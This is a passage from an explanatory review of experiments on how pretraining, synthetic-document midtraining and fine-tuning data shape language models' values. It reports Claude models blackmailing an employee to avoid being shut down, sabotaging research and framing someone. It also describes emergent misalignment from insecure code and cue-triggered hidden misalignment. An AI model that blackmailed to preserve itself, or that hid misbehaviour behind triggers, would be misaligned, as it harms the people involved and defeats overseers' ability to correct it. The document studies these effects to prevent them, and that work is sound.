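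Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions in its internal activity, so some concepts share directions. The team measures this overlap, or entanglement, for a concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and showing the network more examples of them reduced the overlap. If toxicity has a direction largely to itself, training or steering can suppress it without disturbing much else. The larger models fit this account, since simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately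 from the internal activity of the model that had read 4chan.

A similar process could explain why bad examples of AI helped in the end. A model that has read many detailed accounts of deceptive AI may represent deception more clearly, and post-training can then act on that representation. But bad examples added late left the model worse than the baseline even after post-training, at about 45%. Li and colleagues mixed the forum posts in throughout training, so their experiment can't show whether timing causes the difference. At the start of midtraining, the misaligned share also fell sharply for the model given bad examples throughout, although the proportion of bad examples in its text had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no error in their set-up that would explain the drop.

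*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests timing using the data from *Safety Pretraining*. The team trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then introduced the rewritten documents, refusals and other additions. With ordinary sampling, the base models that received the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. When sampling used the warning marker to avoid harmful continuations, starting at 0% was best.

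A model that switches later also sees fewer of the added documents, so this design can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity. Sam and colleagues note that more of these documents did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own. They suggest, but have not tested, that a model may need a general understanding of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about harm.

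### How far the results on AI behaviour extend

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simple test. Their models were not capable enough to use tools or carry out long tasks, so the questions measure which action a model selects, not whether it would take that action. The questions do appear to measure something real, since the models chose the misaligned option much more often after the team fine-tuned them on harmful advice to produce emergent misalignment.

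The effect on character seems to have been narrow. The good examples lowered the base model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of the differences in personality. This is consistent with the model having learned how an AI behaves in the situations described without becoming kinder in general.

Other models reached similar scores without any such documents. Olmo 2 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned option 7.7% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9.3% for the best model trained on ordinary text plus good examples throughout. Olmo was also much more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but the documents might not add much to a model with better training overall. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning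 or training on a constitution, both of which leading developers now use.

Each condition also had only one training run, so the paper's margins of error reflect different wordings of the questions, not variation between training runs. Tice and colleagues cite research that found language-model training fairly stable from run to run. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%, which also appeared on the withheld questions and in the models with late insertion. It could more easily explain smaller differences, such as the advantage of the model with bad examples after post-training.

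The results may not hold for much larger models. Tice and colleagues cite a study by Ji and colleagues suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and amount of data. Ji and colleagues also found that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when trained further, but the 6.9-billion-parameter models did not. Their shares of misaligned responses stayed close to their levels after post-training, even after further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. A full training run cost about $35,000, so a large developer could afford to repeat the comparison at a greater scale.

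The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and no version of the pretraining text was consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

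*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar result from a small artificial system in which researchers could easily vary the share of undesirable examples in pretraining. The share had little effect on how widely bad behaviour spread after narrow fine-tuning on an easy task. The system did not use natural language, so the experiment can't show whether text that explains why a harmful action is wrong would protect better than text that omits such actions.

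## Experiments that add documents about values late in training

Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned answers by adding documents late in training, but those documents described situations close to the ones in their test. Developers hope that a model trained on documents about a character's principles will also follow those principles in situations that no document describes.

### From a description to an action

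Pangolin, the assistant described as answering in German, comes from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023). The researchers invented seven chatbots with one task each, such as Albatross, which answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned the base version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, only on descriptions of the chatbots. Then they asked it to reply as one of the chatbots and checked whether it did that chatbot's task.

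Training on 300 copies of the same sentence about each chatbot didn't work. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each sentence, the score rose to 17%. A model can probably reduce its loss on a repeated sentence by memorising the words, but paraphrases share little except the fact they express.

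Recalling a description was easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to recall what each chatbot does, but larger ones were better at behaving that way. The best score was only 9% when the prompt named just the company that made the chatbot, which required the model to combine facts from two documents.

Descriptions can also affect what a model learns from rewards. In another experiment, the team trained a smaller model to write film reviews as Pangolin, using the reward

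$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{german}(y)$$

Here sentiment runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review $y$ is, and german is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model trained on documents about Pangolin soon wrote in German 88% of the time. It earned almost ten times as much reward as a model trained without them, which never found the bonus. Afterwards the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, because the rewards had reinforced the German that the documents had led it to try.

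Berglund and colleagues studied this ability as a danger, because a model could learn from published papers how to pass safety tests. Developers now use the same ability to teach values.

### How a set of principles becomes training text

The method is known as synthetic document fine-tuning or alignment midtraining. Developers split a written set of principles into separate points, then use language models to write and revise many documents about each one, such as memos, news articles, forum threads and stories. After filtering out errors and near-duplicates, the developers train a base model on the documents with the usual next-token loss, often mixing in ordinary text so that the model keeps its other abilities. They then post-train the model as an assistant.

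Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes which details mattered when the team tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. For each document, the team planned which trait it would show, what Gemini would do, and how the reader would learn why. Early documents often featured a character who criticised Gemini and then suddenly changed their mind, which the team thinks sent an unclear signal. Starting from a short list of traits also worked badly, because the writing model forced the traits into situations where they didn't fit. A longer text that explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them worked better, although the team did not test this separately.

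Developers could instead put the same information into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant explains them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared the two formats and found that documents taught Claude the facts in its constitution more effectively. They suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, while conversations may teach it that the assistant makes things up when users ask about this subject.

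### Blackmail and the pretraining prior

Kutasov and colleagues were trying to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one test, the model reads a fictional company's emails, which show that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Claude sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown.

The researchers considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities had caused it as a side effect, or safety training had not covered some situations, and in those the model fell back on its pretraining prior. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no examples of Claude using tools such as an email account. Faced with an unfamiliar situation, the model apparently treated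 the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

If safety training had taught good conduct mainly to a character called Claude, changing the AI's name should weaken that conduct. The team tested this with a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the prompt called the AI Claude, and much more often when it used a different, randomly chosen name. Some of its good conduct therefore depended on the name. But the test can't show that the bad conduct came from pretraining, because a new name would weaken the effect of safety training wherever the bad conduct came from.

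Changing the prior a model acquires in pretraining is a better test. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other situations in the tests. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one not trained on the stories. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

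One set of about 12,000 stories describes an AI's reasons and feelings as it sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

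Models that could recall more of the constitution also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But they still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently. This difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5, and it suggests that the models did not fully identify with the character in the documents.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect would last by putting four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. Three had already been trained on the constitution documents, and they kept their advantage over the fourth. However, the team chose reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the rewards and the documents favoured similar conduct. They do not expect the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

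### Giving later examples a reason

Documents might also influence what a model learns from example answers. As with Maya and the wallet, the same conduct can follow from several motives, and documents the model trains on beforehand could supply one of them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues, tests this with two models. One trains on documents that connect a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and the other on documents that connect it with America. Both then train on the same example answers in favour of cream cheese. If the documents supply the motive, the first model should come to favour affordable things in general and the second should become more pro-American.

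Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment with six open models. Documents that praise America could make a model more pro-American without any help from the cheese examples. The researchers therefore looked for an effect of the combination beyond the separate effects of its parts:

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{examples}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}} > 0$$

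Each $T$ is a score for the trait after one of the four treatments. Suppose a model scores 0.30 with neither documents nor examples, 0.35 with examples alone, 0.40 with documents alone and 0.60 with both. Adding the separate gains of 0.05 and 0.10 to the starting score would give 0.45, so the combination has an extra effect of 0.15. Documents can supply a motive, but not reliably. Across the six models and two traits, the extra effect was clearly positive in six cases, marginal in one and statistically indistinguishable from zero in five. For Meta's Llama, it was 0.16 for the America trait and about −0.04 for the affordability trait.

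The same method had larger effects on blackmail and similar misconduct. The table shows the original results for two Qwen models from Alibaba:

| Model | Neither | Examples only | Documents and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar rates, with 3% and 11% in the last column. The documents made a large difference to the older model, but most of the newer model's improvement had already come from the examples.

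### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose concern for animals, a value that ordinary safety training hardly covers. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented this concern as part of competent work and as natural for a helpful AI, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. They trained a second copy of the model on compassionate answers to questions about animals.

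A language model then graded both models on 26 new questions, some about fictional species. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the model trained on answers scored 40.4%. But the documents supplied about 5.1 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million, so the difference in scores doesn't show that the document format works better.

The advantage also disappeared quickly. After both models trained on 2,500 examples unrelated to animals, they scored 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The second model's score had risen by 11 points without any further training about animals, so the test probably measures a general style of answering as well as compassion.

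There was some evidence that documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards people than documents about urban density did, and this difference remained after a round of unrelated fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the main effect may have faded because they added the documents to a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments don't test this explanation.

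### A ship dispatcher with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues invented a world of trading ships to test how well values from documents withstand later training. An AI dispatcher receives a list of crews with their prices and records, and assigns one to each voyage. The dispatcher could be motivated by profit or by the Charter, a set of rules about fairness and qualifications. A profit-seeking dispatcher picks the cheapest crew. One that follows the Charter first excludes crews that are unqualified or have already made three voyages that week, then gives priority to the crew with the fewest voyages that year, using further rules to break ties.

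Suppose two crews qualify. One has made three voyages this year and asks for 900 coins, and the other has made seven and asks for 600. Following the Charter would mean choosing the first crew, while maximizing profit would mean choosing the second. If the first crew asked for only 500 coins, both motives would lead to choosing the first crew.

The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters. One version read documents about dispatchers that follow the Charter, another read about dispatchers that maximise profit, and a control read unrelated text. Each midtraining run used 190 million tokens. After general training as assistants, all three learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives agreed. The researchers then tested them on cases in which the motives conflicted. They also repeated the last stage of training with 164 of the examples, or 2%,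 replaced by cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the Charter. The percentages below don't add up to 100 because models sometimes chose a third crew or gave an unusable answer:

| Midtraining documents | Fine-tuning examples | Charter choice | Profit choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% | 7% |
| Unrelated text | All ambiguous | 37% | 55% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% | 82% |
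| Unrelated text | 2% favour profit | 5% | 92% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the motive. Including 164 examples that favoured profit reduced Charter choices from 90% to 13% and cut the advantage over the control model from 53 points to 8. Including 164 examples that favoured the Charter had a smaller but still large effect, reducing the profit-trained model's profit choices from 92% to 46%.

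This result is less strange than the small percentage makes it look. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either, and all the examples that did distinguish between them favoured profit. Bayes' rule shows how far such examples can shift the odds. Suppose that a dispatcher loyal to the Charter would choose profit in a conflict 1% of the time, and a profit-seeker 99% of the time. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds of a profit-seeker by 99. Two of them would turn odds of 13 to 1 in favour of the Charter into odds of more than 700 to 1 against it. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly, but consistent evidence should outweigh documents that act as a prior.

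That is not very reassuring for developers, because real training data contain mistakes and rewards for the wrong behaviour. Increasing midtraining from 190 million tokens to a billion gave little protection, and the model still followed the Charter only 17% of the time after the conflicting examples. Most of the benefit of midtraining also disappeared when 10% of the examples favoured the Charter and another 10% favoured profit.

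Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the Charter's choice cost. After training on ambiguous examples, the Charter-trained model kept choosing the fairer crew as the price difference grew. After training on the 164 profit examples, it was much more likely to depart from the Charter when following it was expensive.

A developer who only interviewed the two models would have missed these changes in how they assigned crews. The models trained with and without the profit examples scored about the same on a quiz about the Charter, recited similar amounts of it when asked how they would choose a crew, and expressed a similar preference for following rules over making money.

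### Rules that no example showed

A main attraction of the method is that documents can cover situations for which developers have no examples. To test this, the researchers used fine-tuning examples in which the dispatcher always followed the Charter but never needed two of its seven rules for choosing a crew. One of these rules limited weekly voyages, and the other gave priority to crews that the dispatcher had passed over more often. Both rules appeared throughout the midtraining documents.

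All the models learned the five rules in the examples almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On cases that depended on the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, did so 37% and 26% of the time. Describing rules in documents therefore changed the models' behavior, but much less than giving examples did.

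Some of the documents contained worked cases, which are close to demonstrations. In a smaller Gemma model trained on ambiguous examples, the full set of documents raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%. A set of the same size without worked cases produced about a third of that gain, raising them to 37%.

The team found a similar weakness with Python 4, an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons. Documents described all of its rules, but the fine-tuning examples used only half of the rules that the researchers tested. During fine-tuning, models got better at using the rules in the examples but used the other half less than before.

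### When rewards replace examples

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, also weakened the Charter's influence. The researchers added the effect of midtraining to an already trained version of Gemma 4. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, this model followed the Charter in 40% of conflicts, compared with 20% for the control. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of examples, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose profit. Finding the lowest price is simpler than applying seven rules in order, so the models may have been more likely to learn it by trial and error.

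The team also trained a version that reasoned in writing before it answered. This version sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter and used its rules to narrow down the crews, then chose the most profitable one anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason these findings conflict with Anthropic's is that later training differed in how well it agreed with the documents. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution documents also encouraged. In the dispatch experiments where the Charter lost most of its influence, later training was either ambiguous or partly opposed to the documents. Documents may have a lasting effect where later training supports them or leaves a question open, and lose influence where it teaches a clear answer of its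 own. This can't explain everything, though, because the two rules that no example showed carried over only weakly even when every example followed the Charter.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 experiment in which the company trained models similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, with one model given documents about well-behaved AI and another given documents about badly behaved AI. The company then trained both in reasoning, mathematics and programming, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the models differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the original study. On more realistic tests with tools, both scored about the same on average as a model trained on neither set.

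In ordinary chat, both kinds of documents improved behaviour, usually by similar amounts. Anthropic's story experiment used a comparison model trained on no extra documents, so part of the improvement it found could come from training on long texts about AI and ethics, whatever the AI in them does. OpenAI suggests that such documents help a model recognise misconduct, so that it learns good behaviour from later rewards more quickly. But on OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AI behaved better than the other, which suggests that the content of the documents also mattered.

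The mix of examples in later training probably matters too. Baines and colleagues repeated the conflict test with the Qwen2.5 model and documents from *Model Spec Midtraining*, replacing some of the good examples with bad ones. With 2% bad examples, the rate of misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model not trained on the documents. The documents protected the model much better than in the dispatch task, but the other 98% of examples supported the documents instead of being neutral. With 20% bad examples, the rate reached 67%, about the same as before either kind of training.

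The values also differ in how familiar they are to the base model. Its training data contains many accounts of decent people who refuse to blackmail anyone, so a few stories may be enough to connect the assistant with such a character. But breaking ties between ship crews by counting how often each has been passed over isn't typical of any familiar kind of person. If midtraining works mainly by selecting a character the model has already learned, it should teach the refusal to blackmail more easily than the tie-breaking rule. None of these experiments compares familiar and unfamiliar values under the same conditions.

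Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied which values go together in training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained models on one value at a time, and measured the effect on the others. If a model's average score for acting on a second value rises from $a$ to $a'$, the effect is

$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a}$$

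so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap and gives 0.5. When the score falls, the formula divides the change by $a$ instead.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted this effect (correlation 0.05). Similarity between a model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted it much better (0.45). A company therefore can't tell from the wording of its principles which ones a model will learn from examples of the others. Liu and colleagues trained on example answers and preference pairs, so it is an open question whether the same relationships hold for documents.

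Differences in technique probably also explain some of the disagreement. Google DeepMind got no positive results for weeks, and its early models could describe the desired traits before they reliably showed them. Its final documents improved conduct on most but not all of its tests. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* that midtraining can influence which traits later training spreads, but that the effect varies with model size, the amount of text and cues in the prompt. Baines and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues in which training on a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when models had to resist pressure.

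Most of the dispatch results come from a single training run per condition, although the same pattern appeared in three models of different sizes. Baines and colleagues had to rely on public descriptions of the method, and they expect leading companies to have more effective versions. Repeating the test with 164 conflicting examples on a model trained with Anthropic's documents would show whether better documents solve the problem.

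## Experiments with fine-tuning on demonstrations

In the ship dispatch experiments, training on 164 example decisions largely undid what the model had learned from the documents. Example answers can have this much influence because they show the model exactly what to output as the assistant. The model imitates the whole answer, including any positions and reasons in it.

### How example answers change a model's positions

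Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on two popular datasets and tested copies saved throughout training. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. The datasets were WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, and Alpaca, a set of model-written tasks and answers meant to teach a model to follow instructions. The 550 test questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote on subjects such as immigration and abortion.

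The team measured how far the average probability of each stance moved, and what share of the training steps passed before it came within the margin of error of its highest or lowest level. On immigration, training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of a neutral stance by 0.01 and of a supportive stance by 0.15. The other models also changed early in training, and WildChat generally moved them further than Alpaca.

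Fine-tuning changed the models' political positions to match those in the training data, though neither dataset was built to teach such positions. Among the training examples that resembled the test questions, the researchers classified 72.3% in WildChat as neutral and 67% in Alpaca as supportive.

These positions come partly from other models. People wrote WildChat's questions, but GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and it tended to avoid taking sides. A model trained on WildChat therefore learns how OpenAI's chatbot handled immigration, not what users thought about it. Alpaca's answers also came from a model. Bhatia and colleagues connect the answers' supportive stance to earlier findings that synthetic datasets tend to be too agreeable. If most questions about a topic describe it favourably, a model that has only learned to agree will score as supportive. Asking questions worded both for and against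 each policy would distinguish agreeableness from a political position.

### Correct conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried to use demonstrations to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people and committing similar misconduct. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in their tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), this lowered the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

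Next, the researchers changed how Claude wrote the example answers. They gave it extra instructions, such as opposing deception and leaving final decisions to people, and removed these instructions before training. The answers still showed correct conduct, but now they also discussed ethics. In one, an assistant tempted to alter performance data explains that this would be falsifying records and that it must work openly within the rules. Answers written without the instructions more often ignored the unethical option or rejected it briefly. The best set of instructions lowered the rate to about 3%.

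| Example answers | Training tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct conduct with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Correct conduct with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gain. But reasons may not be the only thing that changed. An assistant told to defer to people and avoid deception probably also acts more cautiously, and the model could have copied that caution. The 3% is also the best result from several sets of instructions, so a fresh test might give a slightly worse result.

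Still, it makes sense that reasons would help, because good conduct alone fits several motives, as with Maya and the wallet. An assistant that explains why falsifying records is wrong is more likely to be acting out of honesty than fear of getting caught, and honesty applies to many situations besides sabotage.

The advice examples in the last row resemble the tests less, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold and suggests ways to speed up the response while keeping people in charge of the most serious decisions. About 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice conversations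 also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct.

Most of the benefit depended on one editing step, in which a new copy of Claude, shown the relevant part of the constitution, rewrote each of Claude's draft answers to fit it better. When the researchers left this step out, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. When they instead left out a similar rewrite of the users' questions, this raised the rate only to 2%. So the format of an advice conversation was not enough by itself. The principles that Anthropic's staff had written reached the model mainly through the edited answers, although the experiment doesn't identify which edits mattered.

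Training on near copies of a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Demonstrations can also teach far more than the developer intended. In the original demonstration of emergent misalignment, in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a set of eight questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

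*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original experiment. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. This fits the Bayesian account, because the request gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing insecure code.

Harmless examples can also have broad effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. All the answers were factually defensible and passed a content filter. One version of the answers favoured free markets and low public spending, and another leaned left. Each model's answers shifted in the direction of its training data on criminal justice, the environment, holiday plans and other subjects that weren't in that data. Answers about trivial matters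 such as jigsaw puzzles hardly changed.

The researchers also asked the models open questions, such as what they thought of a particular social group. The original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and a model trained on 100 conversations in which a conservative country music fan discusses songs gave them 51% of the time. A language model judged these answers, but the general political shift also appeared in multiple-choice tests that needed no judge.

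In one control, rewriting the economics answers in an ordinary chatbot's tone, with the same content, weakened the effect. A distinctive voice may make it easier for the model to infer what kind of person is speaking. In another control, a model trained on deliberately balanced answers ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so text that its editors consider neutral can still shift a model that started from a different position.

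### When emergent misalignment appears

Later experiments have reproduced emergent misalignment in many models, but its strength varies widely. The largest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. It expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same questions scored close to zero.

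Ministral, at one end of this range, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. The result for Qwen, at the other end, may depend on the training method, LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the model's parameters. Because of Qwen's unusual design, the training left an important part of most layers unchanged.

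Other replications have been less successful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, mostly at the largest sizes. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where the training data combined bad advice with ordinary chat, only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

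Training details explain some of the variation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the bad examples fell, so a lightly trained model may show little of it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

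A replication that uses only the usual test, the eight original questions, could also miss changes in a model's behaviour and report no effect. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave, on average, no misaligned answers to these questions, but their discrimination scores rose by 0.18.

### Whether human-written examples have the same effect

Language models generated most of the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, but the characters these datasets bring out seem to come from human writing. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that can push the model towards misalignment. The feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text.

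In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing could cause misalignment directly. They first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice on the same subjects. The researchers next identified the features that the bad advice had strengthened and searched a million web pages for text that activated them. Many of the pages they found were about villains, domination or manipulation.

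Fine-tuning on these pages, presented as answers to suitable questions, did not reliably make the models misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. GPT-4o mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, and fine-tuning on these raised the rate to as much as 10.4%, with far less incoherence. Questions and answers based on random web pages reached only 4.0% in the same model. The dark subject matter therefore contributed, but it had a much larger effect when written as an assistant's reply.

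Zhang and colleagues got a different result with human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They trained one model on the most upvoted answer to each question and another on the most downvoted. Both models became broadly misaligned, and the downvoted answers had the stronger effect. The texts were already in a question-and-answer format, which may be why they caused misalignment when Vetter and colleagues' web pages didn't.

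Most of the popular answers were presumably helpful, so it is surprising that they had any effect. Perhaps training on the style of a human forum moved the model away from the style in which it had learned to be safe. If so, some of the behavior that looks like learned malice is the result of the model forgetting its safety training. The downvoted answers did more harm, which suggests that their quality or tone mattered too.

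### Changing what the examples imply

The educational insecure code suggests that this kind of transfer can be prevented by keeping the answers but changing what they imply about the assistant. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when the model is in use. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

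The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on three datasets, including one of insecure code, but the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction of similar length and wording that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect.

The likely explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising. Before a model turns its scores for possible tokens into probabilities, each token has a score $z$. If the correct token has probability $p$, the training loss $L$ pushes that token's score up with a strength of

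$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

If the model gives an insecure line of code a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If the instruction raises the probability to 80%, the push is only 0.20, so training changes the model much less. This also explains why the instruction has to bring out the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to, possibly because safety-trained models refuse them. Asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

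But inoculation can leave the bad behaviour tied to a cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on ordinary questions but became misaligned when the prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. Similarly, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned educational purposes, an effect the original experiment missed.

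Mixing good examples with bad ones can also leave misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples and ordinary chat the rest, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to format them as Python code. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code also failed to remove the problem. *Activation Oracles* included ordinary chat in its training data too, so the low rates it reports could hide misalignment that its test questions didn't trigger.

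These models had learned to associate particular cues with particular behaviours. Dubiński and colleagues still found the remedies useful because the remedies lowered the rate of misconduct even when the cue was present. Inoculation left a smaller amount of hidden misalignment when the example answers came from the model being trained or included written reasoning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

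In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a model learning a preference from examples that had no visible connection to it, unlike those in the experiments above. They called this subliminal learning. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed any output that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

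Their explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into changes in the model's output on the number lists. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters change by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

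$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

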